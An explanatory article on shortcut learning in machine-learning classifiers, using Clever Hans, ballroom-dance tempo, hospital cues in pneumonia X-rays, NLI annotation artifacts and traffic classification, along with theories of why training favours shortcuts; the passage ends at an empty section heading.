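# Shortcut learning: how classifiers predict a label from the wrong cue, and how to test for it

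## What a shortcut is

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that a trained system relies on and that predicts the right label in the available data, but is not what the label names. A common example is a program that identifies cows in photographs by the grass beneath them. The program is usually right because most photographs of cows show grass, but it fails when a cow stands on a beach. Researchers have found shortcuts in systems that read chest X-rays, compare sentences, classify internet traffic and name the dance that goes with a piece of music. A system that relies on a shortcut can do very well on a test and badly afterwards, because the test data contain the same cue as the training data.

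### Training and testing

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or ten seconds of audio, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers collect examples, label each one, and run a training procedure, rather than writing rules for telling, say, cows from horses. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

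Agreement on those examples proves little, since a program with enough internal numbers can store the answers. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and score the program on them. They usually pick these held-out examples at random from the same collection, which makes the two parts alike, including in their accidental patterns. If nine in ten of the cow photographs show grass, then about nine in ten will show it in both the training part and the test part. A program that has learned only "grass means cow" will find about 90% of the cows in the test, the same as a program that recognizes cows by their shape and misses one in ten.

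Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under one name. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks (public datasets with a fixed test) but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, each small image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A plain neural network trained on these images did very well on new ones made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. The network had learned to use position, which no test on images made the original way could have revealed.

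The example also shows how a shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitted program has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it fails the ordinary test on held-out examples. A program that relies on a shortcut passes that test and fails only when the data change. More examples from the same source usually reduce overfitting but do little against a shortcut, because the new photographs of cows show grass as well.

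Label noise is a different fault, in which some examples carry the wrong label, such as a cow marked "horse". A dataset can offer a shortcut even when every label is correct. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) observe in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that such cues in a text dataset don't make any particular example incorrect; the problem is the mix of examples.

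### Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same problem in animals long before classifiers existed. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse in Germany, Clever Hans, that seemed to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. Von Osten was not cheating, and a commission of 13 experts assembled by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

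Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, solved the case by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. His book *Clever Hans* reports that, with cards showing numerals, the horse was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men knew both numbers.

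The horse evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. To find out what, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. Earlier, with the smaller blinders that von Osten preferred, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, so Hans seemed to need no visual help.

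Pfungst identified the cue by watching the questioners. After asking a question, a person leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the person's head jerked up slightly and involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for three plus four and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same outcome. In ordinary demonstrations, the head jerk always came at the correct count, so more of them could not have shown which of the two Hans was responding to.

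### "Horses" that listen to music

In *The "Horse" Inside*, Bob Sturm (2016), a researcher on music and computing, uses the word "horse", after Hans, for a system that appears to solve a particular problem when it does not. An investigator can't ask a simple music classifier how it recognises a waltz, just as nobody could ask Hans how he did his sums. The investigator can only play it recordings and see which labels come back, so the test depends on choosing recordings that a system using the wrong method would mislabel.

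Sturm's case was a classifier for ballroom dances, trained on a public collection of recordings called Ballroom. The collection's makers wanted systems to learn the rhythmic patterns of the dances. But the dances also tend to differ in tempo, and later tests with slowed and sped-up music showed that systems trained on the recordings depended on tempo.

Tempo and rhythmic pattern are separate properties of music. Tempo is the speed of the beat, in beats per minute (BPM). Sturm describes a rhythmic pattern as a combination of metre (the grouping of beats into bars) with the relative timing and the accents of the notes. Because the timing is relative, the same pattern can be played at different tempos. For example, the makers of Ballroom give one bar as typical of both the cha cha and the rumba: three crotchets followed by two quavers. A crotchet lasts one beat and a quaver half a beat, so the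 bar has four beats. A beat takes 60/120 = 0.5 seconds at 120 BPM and 0.6 seconds at 100 BPM.

| Note | Starts at, 120 BPM | Starts at, 100 BPM | Share of the bar gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crotchet | 0.00 s | 0.00 s | 0 |
| Second crotchet | 0.50 s | 0.60 s | 1/4 |
| Third crotchet | 1.00 s | 1.20 s | 1/2 |
| First quaver | 1.50 s | 1.80 s | 3/4 |
| Second quaver | 1.75 s | 2.10 s | 7/8 |
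| Next bar | 2.00 s | 2.40 s | 1 |

Every time in the slower version is 1.2 times as long as in the faster one, but the last column is the same for both, so a listener hears one pattern played at two speeds. A classifier that had learned this pattern should therefore give both versions the same label, while one that had learned tempo might not. Different patterns can also share a tempo, as four even crotchets at 120 BPM do with the faster version above.

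### Correlation, confounder, intervention

In the ballroom case, the rhythmic pattern is the concept, which is what the label should name. Tempo is a cue, a property of the input that one can use to predict the label. The link between tempo and label is a spurious correlation to the extent that it comes from which recordings the collectors happened to gather and may not hold elsewhere.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a formula for the statistical part. An attribute *a* and a label *y* are associated when P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. If 20% of all photographs in a collection show cows, but 60% of those with grass do, grass meets the condition. So does having horns and an udder. The formula covers every informative attribute, including those that belong to the concept itself, so a person has to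 judge which associations are spurious. That judgement depends on what the label is for. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from network security. When a device opens an encrypted connection, it often sends the name of the server it is trying to reach. That name can be a legitimate cue for identifying applications but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware may vary the name to escape detection.

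A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and it becomes a shortcut only when a trained system relies on it, which some systems do not. Showing that tempo predicts the dance in a collection of recordings therefore does not show that a particular classifier uses tempo.

The meaning of "confounder" varies from field to field. Here it means a variable so closely tied to the concept in an experiment that nobody can separate their effects on the score. Suppose that every rumba in a test is slow and every jive is fast. A high score is then equally consistent with a system that recognises patterns and one that measures speed. In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, a confounder is typically a common cause that makes two other variables move together. Much machine-learning research departs from that usage, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious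 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), and some papers use the word as a synonym for "shortcut". The vocabulary is unsettled more generally. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) report that separate groups of researchers pursue the same goal under different names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, and mostly cite their own group.

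To deal with a confounder, the experimenter intervenes by setting one variable and holding the others fixed. Pfungst kept the horse, the blinders and the question the same and changed only whether Hans could see the questioner. With music, the experimenter can play the same recording more slowly.

### X-rays, sentences and network traffic

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a medical case. The researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions,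 but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana.

The cue was the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a rule that ranks X-rays only by hospital gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network can easily follow such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. Within a single hospital, where the cue is useless, the pneumonia network had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A good part of its 0.931 on the pooled data must therefore come from telling the hospitals apart.

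The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence on its own, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and hospitals differ in many ways besides how common the disease is. So the team built artificial training groups, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two training sites. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same and varied only how the cases were split between the sites. When the rates at the two sites were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the training sites. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network scored higher on X-rays from the training sites, but not on those from Indiana.

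The text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, its makers showed premises to paid workers and had them write a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers' wording varied with the label. To contradict a premise they often used words such as "nobody" or "never", and to write something merely possible they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentence longer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels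 from the hypothesis alone in datasets that language models wrote.

If a classifier that sees only half of each question can predict the label better than chance, that half must contain cues to the label. It is harder to establish whether systems that see the whole question use those cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test into items that their half-question classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the system relies on the cues, although the second set may also be harder for other reasons.

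Ravuru and Srivastava tested directly whether classifiers rely on suspected cues, using MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI. They had one language model edit a cue out of a sentence pair while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and had a second model check the edit. They then measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. It fell for nine of ten cues with BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained on the task. With RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, it fell for six, and the contradiction cues that affected BERT did not affect RoBERTa.

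In the third case, from November 2026, the task is to identify what kind of application produced a stream of encrypted data. Network operators want to know this but cannot read the contents, so classifiers use the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested one such classifier on 75 recordings of mobile traffic, each containing a single application. They used macro-F1, which measures how well a classifier finds the members of each class without raising false alarms, averaged over the classes, with a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.992 when they divided the traffic at random, so that pieces of one recording landed in both training and test, but 0.567 when they kept each recording on one side.

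A trivial program given only the recording each piece came from reached 0.983 under the random division. The main classifier never received that information, so if it recognised recordings, it did so from traces in the packets. However, the fall from 0.992 overstates the effect, because some applications have only one or two recordings, and keeping these whole can put an entire application in the test part. In one division, all the traffic from the game Roblox was in the test part, and the only training traffic with the same label came from a different application, Zepeto. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their lower figure reflects both new recordings and new applications.

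In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used similar data and varied only the share of source addresses, which identify the sending machine, that appeared in both training and test. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 32 to 33 percentage points in the two classifiers they tried. After they removed the addresses and other identifying fields and retrained, the same change raised accuracy by about 8 points. Most of the original gain had therefore come from recognising the sender by these fields, and the remaining 8 points suggest that other features of a machine's traffic also identify it.

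## Why training settles on a shortcut

Training favors classifiers with a low average error on the training examples, and nothing in the procedure specifies which concept the labels stand for. If a shortcut predicts the labels better than the concept does, a classifier that uses the shortcut will have the lower error. This explains many shortcuts, but not those that classifiers learn even when the concept alone would predict every label correctly. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed several explanations for those, some of which conflict.

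### When the shortcut predicts better than the concept

Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of rumbas and jives, and a program extracts two cues from each recording. The first is tempo, recorded as slow or fast. Most rumbas are slow and most jives are fast, and tempo matches the dance 95% of the time. The second is the rhythmic pattern, recorded as rumba-like or jive-like. The program measures rhythm imperfectly, so this cue matches the dance only 80% of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so within either dance, an unusual tempo does not change the chance of a wrong rhythm reading.

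A slow tempo is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for a rumba as for a jive, and a rumba-like reading is 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as likely. Because the cues are independent given the label, these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add. Let *t* be +1 for slow and −1 for fast, and *r* be +1 for rumba-like and −1 for jive-like. The log-odds of a rumba are

log [P(rumba) / P(jive)] = *t* log 19 + *r* log 4 = 2.94*t* + 1.39*r*.

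The best classifier predicts "rumba" when this sum is positive and "jive" when it is negative. Logistic regression, a standard method that fits one weight per cue, learns these two weights given enough recordings. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the classifier follows tempo whenever the cues disagree, so the rhythm reading changes its confidence but never its answer.

| Tempo matches the dance | Rhythm reading matches | Classifier's answer | Share of the collection | Share once tempo is unrelated to the dance |
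|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | 76% | 40% |
| Yes | No | Right | 19% | 10% |
| No | Yes | Wrong | 4% | 40% |
| No | No | Wrong | 1% | 10% |

The classifier is right on 95% of the collection. On music where tempo is unrelated to the dance, it is right half the time, no better than chance. A classifier that used only the rhythm reading would score 80% on both sets of music, but anyone comparing the two classifiers on held-out recordings from the collection would choose the one that follows tempo.

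More recordings from the same source would not change this. In a sample of 100 recordings, the match rates would typically be off by about 2 percentage points for tempo and 4 for rhythm, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.2 and 0.4. The larger sample only makes it more certain that tempo is the better predictor in this collection. The program would use rhythm instead of tempo only if the collection changed so that tempo matched less than 80% of the time, or if the program could read rhythm correctly more than 95% of the time.

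*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with nearly the same structure. The task was to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Each digit was also red or green, and the colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. A network trained on these images scored 91.1% on them, but 23.7% on test images in which the colour matched only 10% of the time. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. Colour alone would have given the first network about 10% on the test, so shape had some influence on it.

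Ordinary tuning can increase reliance on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the concept, plus random noise, while a second cue correlates with the concept. Plain regression gives the second cue no weight on average. But developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, because this usually improves predictions on new data, and splitting the weight between correlated cues makes that penalty smaller. For example, let the concept and the cue each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the label equal the concept. The right weights are 1 and 0. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, they become about 0.73 and 0.23.

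Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest test error always lies in a range where reliance on the spurious cue is positive and still grows as the penalty increases. So a developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will end up with a model that relies on the cue to some extent. Delzer and Bender point out that such data may also contain too few exceptions to the spurious correlation for the choice to be reliable.

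### When the concept predicts perfectly

CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs, and one common task is to label each person's hair as blond or dark. A classifier could do this from the hair alone. But most of the blond people in the collection are women, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a standard image network on the task. Its average accuracy was 94.61%, but its accuracy on blond men was 40.35%. Researchers call the second figure the worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by label and cue, here hair colour and gender, and report the lowest accuracy of any group.

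The network's failure must come from how it learned from a limited number of examples. The calculation for rumbas and jives cannot explain this result, because here the hair determines the label. Gender adds no further information, so the best rule for the training data gives gender no weight.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules and leave complicated ones unlearned. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using invented data so that they could measure simplicity. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, and each number was a cue that determined the label by itself. One cue needed only a single threshold, with one class above it and the other below. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a rule needed four thresholds. After training, the researchers shuffled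 a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded cues at once made no difference. The networks could learn the banded cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

Shah and colleagues then limited the simple cue to at most 95% accuracy. They used seven bands for the other cues, which remained perfect. The networks scored 94% to 95% on test data and still fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled. They scored over 98% on the training data, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions to that cue. This result is stronger than the one with rumbas and jives because the networks used a 95% cue although perfect ones were available.

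A version with pictures had a similar result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. But in an ordinary photograph, it is hard to tell in advance which cue is simple. Bombari and Mondelli observe that definitions like counting thresholds don't explain what makes a boat or its background easy to learn. For linear regression, they propose that a cue is simple when most of its variation lies in a few directions.

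### How learning one cue can stop another

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. At each training step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error, then adjusts them all to reduce it. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the push from one example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), where the margin *m* is the log-odds that the network currently gives to the correct label. This factor falls from 0.5 in an untrained network, where *m* = 0, to 0.0067 when *m* reaches 5, about 75 times smaller. So if the network quickly learns one cue that is enough to label most examples correctly, those examples have almost no further effect on training, and the network may never learn a slower cue that they also contain.

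The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), which describes how frequent features keep a network from learning rarer ones in the same class. In the 2020 paper, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the classes, and the network separated them by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not bring the curved boundary back.

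They also proved, for a simplified network with two linked cues, that strengthening the dominant cue reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. This starvation can help when the dominant cue also holds in the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker, accidental patterns.

### The margin argument

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) argued in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that simplicity alone cannot explain why networks rely on shortcuts. In the tasks they studied, networks relied on the shortcut even though it was sometimes wrong and an equally simple rule based on the concept predicted the label perfectly.

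A toy dataset describes each photograph of a cow or camel with two numbers, one for the animal (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data like this approaches the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. That solution ignores the background, however rare the cows on sand and camels on grass are, so the toy dataset does not reproduce the reliance on background seen in classifiers trained on real photographs.

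The toy dataset leaves out the differences between cows. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate real images by the concept grow with the number of images, probably because a larger collection contains more odd cases. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by also using the background. A small weight on the background is enough to classify the many cows on grass and camels on sand, so the weights on shape only have to fit the few exceptions.

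How much a classifier can shrink its shape weights by using the background depends on *q*, the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background cue is +1 or −1, the max-margin weight on it provably lies between 1 − 2√*q* and 1/*q* − 1. If the exceptions are so few that *q* = 0.01, this weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the background can turn right answers into wrong ones. If *q* = 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

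Nagarajan and colleagues found that reliance on a shortcut also comes from how slowly training corrects it. If the background matches the label with probability *p*, the first step of gradient descent increases the background's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.9 when *p* is 0.95. Later steps reverse this increase, but they get smaller as the error falls, so the remaining reliance shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(time). To isolate this effect, the researchers took a balanced set of images and copied the ones in which the cue matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no distinct images, so it doesn't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the cue. The researchers concluded that even the simplest tasks have no single mechanism of failure.

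Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, produced shortcut learning in a plain logistic regression model. Each of their 1,000 training examples consisted of 300 numbers. One number was equal to the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the label's sign only 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The trained model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. The model had used the shortcut for roughly 900 training examples and memorised the rest from their noise.

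The shortcut was ten times as large, so it needed only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, and the max-margin solution therefore favoured it. The model had 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, so the result can't be explained by overparameterisation (having more adjustable numbers than training examples), which other researchers had blamed. Puli and colleagues also proved that, on these data, a linear classifier that gives every example the same margin must use only the concept. They proposed training methods that make the margins more equal.

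Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the search for large margins is the only major cause. They analysed linear networks trained to minimise squared error, which does not seek the largest margin, on data that form clusters. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the weight along a cluster's direction is

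*w* = *πd* / (*v* + *πd*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *d* the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the data, with *d* = 1. If *v* is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times as much influence. If *v* is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance nearly disappears. A shortcut that most examples share forms the large clusters, so it dominates whenever the examples within a cluster vary enough. Lim and colleagues also showed that a strong penalty on large margins brings a linear network to this same squared-error solution, shortcut included.

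The two results come from different data. One number equals the label exactly in Puli and colleagues' example, so equal margins are possible. The examples in Lim and colleagues' clusters are spread out in every direction, so no linear rule can give them all the same margin. Photographs of cows are probably more like the clusters, in which case controlling the margin should reduce the reliance on a shortcut but not eliminate it.

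More basically, the margin argument is in tension with simplicity bias. Nagarajan, Puli and their respective colleagues attribute shortcuts to training that finds the largest margin, but the networks Shah and colleagues studied relied on one simple cue and had much smaller margins than was possible. The findings differ partly because "margin" has two meanings. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that a network can have the largest possible margin in its internal representation of the data while its boundary runs very close to the examples themselves.

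### How easily a network can extract a cue

The factor of ten in Puli and colleagues' data points to a property that the match rate does not measure. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how predictive a cue is (how reliably it indicates the label) from how available it is (how easily a model can extract it from the input). A background, for example, may be highly available because it fills most of the picture.

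The researchers generated data with two cues and varied how predictive and how available each cue was. The less available cue gave the right label 90% of the time, and the more available one did so at most that often. The best classifier for such data may use both cues to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more each model relied on the more available cue than the best classifier did. When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied mainly on that cue even when it was less predictive. In another version, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. An image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if the square was more predictive.

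Hermann and colleagues found evidence in more natural images using Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds. They made the bird predict the label 99% of the time and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the label, so the difference must come from how easy the background was to use.

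Lim and colleagues proposed a way to measure availability in real datasets. In the theory of very wide networks, training reduces the error along each direction at its own rate, as e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is time, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is a constant specific to the direction. A direction with ten times the *λ* takes a tenth of the time. They measure how closely a labelling aligns with the fast directions. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the alignment was higher for what they call shortcut labels than for the true labels. However, they found the shortcut labels by looking for a labelling that fitted the network's predictions. The result therefore shows that the network had learned easy labellings, but not that the measure could have identified them beforehand.

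The accounts also differ on linear models. Hermann and colleagues proved that a linear network has no bias towards the more available cue, but that a network with one layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, does. Yet Puli and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both described linear models that relied on a shortcut. Different assumptions explain much of the discrepancy. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, and in that case Lim and colleagues' formula also gives nearly equal weights. The data in Hermann and colleagues' experiments also lacked the hundreds of noise values that let Puli and colleagues' model memorise its exceptions. Replacing a network with a linear model therefore does not necessarily protect against shortcuts.

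### More data, larger networks and pretraining

With rumbas and jives, more data from the same source was useless because tempo was the better predictor. The case is different when the concept is better but harder to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. Its expected length is

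*L* + *N* × *D*,

plus a term that is the same for every rule. *L* is the number of bits needed to state the rule, *N* the number of examples, and *D* the average number of extra bits per example. A simple shortcut has a small *L* and a larger *D*.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while the concept takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The concept gives the shorter description once 0.15*N* exceeds 900, that is, with more than 6,000 examples. With fewer, the shortcut's description is shorter. If the shortcut also had the smaller *D*, as tempo does, no number of examples would make the concept's description shorter.

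The same formula implies that too much data can bring a shortcut back. Suppose a third rule takes 5,000 bits because it encodes many small signs of where each image came from, and needs no extra bits per example. A learner would switch from the concept to this rule at 80,000 examples, since 0.05 × 80,000 = 4,000, the difference in *L*. It would therefore use the concept only between 6,000 and 80,000 examples. To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits with a colour as the simple shortcut and a bank of small watermarks as the complicated one. They report that the networks switched cues in the predicted order.

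Results on Waterbirds fit the first part of this account. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of the data for a fixed number of steps. A random subset has about the same correlation between bird and background as the full dataset. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Here, more data from the same source reduced the failure, though it did not remove the correlation. They also compared ways of choosing 10% of the images and found that classifiers with similar average accuracy could have very different worst-group accuracy.

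The classifiers in that study were pretrained, meaning they learned from a large general collection of images before they learned from the bird images. Pretraining therefore does not prevent shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues also found that changing the background affected pretrained networks, and Lim and colleagues used a pretrained network in their tests on Waterbirds and CelebA. Pretraining may still affect which shortcuts a model uses. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test, the language model RoBERTa relied on fewer of the suspected cues than BERT, and the two were pretrained differently.

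The effect of model size is less clear. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, networks with more layers had a stronger bias towards the available cue. Bombari and Mondelli instead varied the number of random features that a model computes from its input, and proved that increasing it acts like changing the penalty on large weights. In their analysis, the effect of size on the use of a spurious cue therefore depends on how large that penalty already is. The networks in the experiments on photographs are far smaller than the largest models of 2026, so the results may not hold for those models.

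Marty and colleagues' theory suggests why pretraining could make a network either less or more likely to rely on a shortcut. The length of a rule depends on what the learner can already do. A network that has learned the shapes of birds from millions of other pictures needs fewer bits to state a rule about shape, and may switch to that rule after fewer examples. But the same pretraining may also have taught it to recognise lakes, forests and the marks of particular cameras, which would shorten rules based on those cues too.

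## Decide what the label should mean and list the other cues that predict it

An investigator who suspects a shortcut must first decide what the label should mean. Sturm and Flexer (2023) observe in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* that a label in the Ballroom dataset, such as "waltz", can mean a rhythm, a type of dance or a strict tempo requirement. A classifier that measures only tempo is unsuitable for finding waltz rhythms, but it would work well for checking whether a recording meets the tempo requirement for a waltz. The investigator then lists the other properties of the input that predict the label and measures how well each one predicts it alone.

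### The Ballroom dataset and its tempo rules

The dataset holds 698 excerpts of about 30 seconds each. Researchers downloaded them around 2004 from BallroomDancers.com, a website with lessons and music for ballroom dancers. The site gave the dance and tempo of each recording, and *Ballroom* (Gouyon, 2006) lists the number of excerpts for each of the eight dances.

In *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns*, Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer (2004) studied rhythmic patterns in the collection and used its dance labels to test whether particular patterns are typical of particular genres. Ballroom music suited them because listeners mostly agree on which dance a piece is for.

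But the site sold music for dance competitions, and competitions regulate tempo. Bodies such as the World DanceSport Federation set a narrow tempo range for each dance, which keeps events uniform and makes them demanding, according to Sturm and Flexer. The table compares the 2014 limits that Sturm gives with the slowest and fastest tempos that Dixon and colleagues measured in recordings of each dance. For samba, Dixon and colleagues counted two beats for each beat in the rules, so the table shows their samba tempos halved.

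| Dance | Excerpts | Competition tempo (BPM) | Tempo in the collection (BPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 110 | 84–90 | 78–106 |
| Samba | 86 | 100–104 | 69–124 |
| Rumba | 98 | 100–108 | 73–145 |
| Cha cha | 111 | 120–128 | 92–137 |
| Tango | 86 | 124–132 | 112–135 |
| Jive | 60 | 168–176 | 124–182 |
| Viennese waltz | 65 | 174–180 | 168–186 |
| Quickstep | 82 | 200–208 | 189–216 |

The dances' full tempo ranges overlap a good deal, but few recordings are near the extremes. Gouyon and Dixon (2004), in *Dance Music Classification*, assumed a limited range for each dance, such as 116 to 128 BPM for the cha cha, and only 54 of the 698 recordings fell outside the range for their dance. Knowing the tempo of a recording in this collection is therefore usually enough to narrow the dance down to one or two.

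### Instruments, metre and cues without a name

Besides tempo, the instruments also predict the dance, and a system that recognised them could label much of the collection without any information about rhythm. Sturm listened to the recordings and found that only the tangos feature the bandoneon, a relative of the concertina. The sambas have whistles and Brazilian percussion that appear nowhere else in the collection. Jives and quicksteps often have brass and tom-toms, but the quicksteps add woodwinds. Rumbas and waltzes both use string orchestras, and the rumbas also have chimes and congas. Cha chas often combine a piano with a cowbell and a guiro, a ridged gourd that the player scrapes.

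Metre is another cue, although Sturm's definition of rhythmic pattern includes it. All the waltzes are in triple metre and none of the other dances are, so a system that detects groups of three beats can pick out the waltzes without using anything else about their rhythm.

A list of rival cues is never certain to be complete, because some cues do not correspond to anything a listener would name. Sturm described each ten-second stretch of music by a curve that shows how closely the sound resembles itself after each delay of up to four seconds. He gave a simple classifier only three numbers from each curve: its mean, its variance and how often it crossed the value 0.5. The classifier got over 70% of the labels right, although it is unclear what these numbers have to do with music.

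An investigator can also shorten the list by removing cues that are missing from the system's input. Sturm and Flexer trained several classifiers on a description of when notes begin, which contains little about the character of the sound. They could therefore rule out instruments as an explanation for the scores, but not tempo, because the timing of notes also reveals how fast the music is.

### Training on the suspect cue alone

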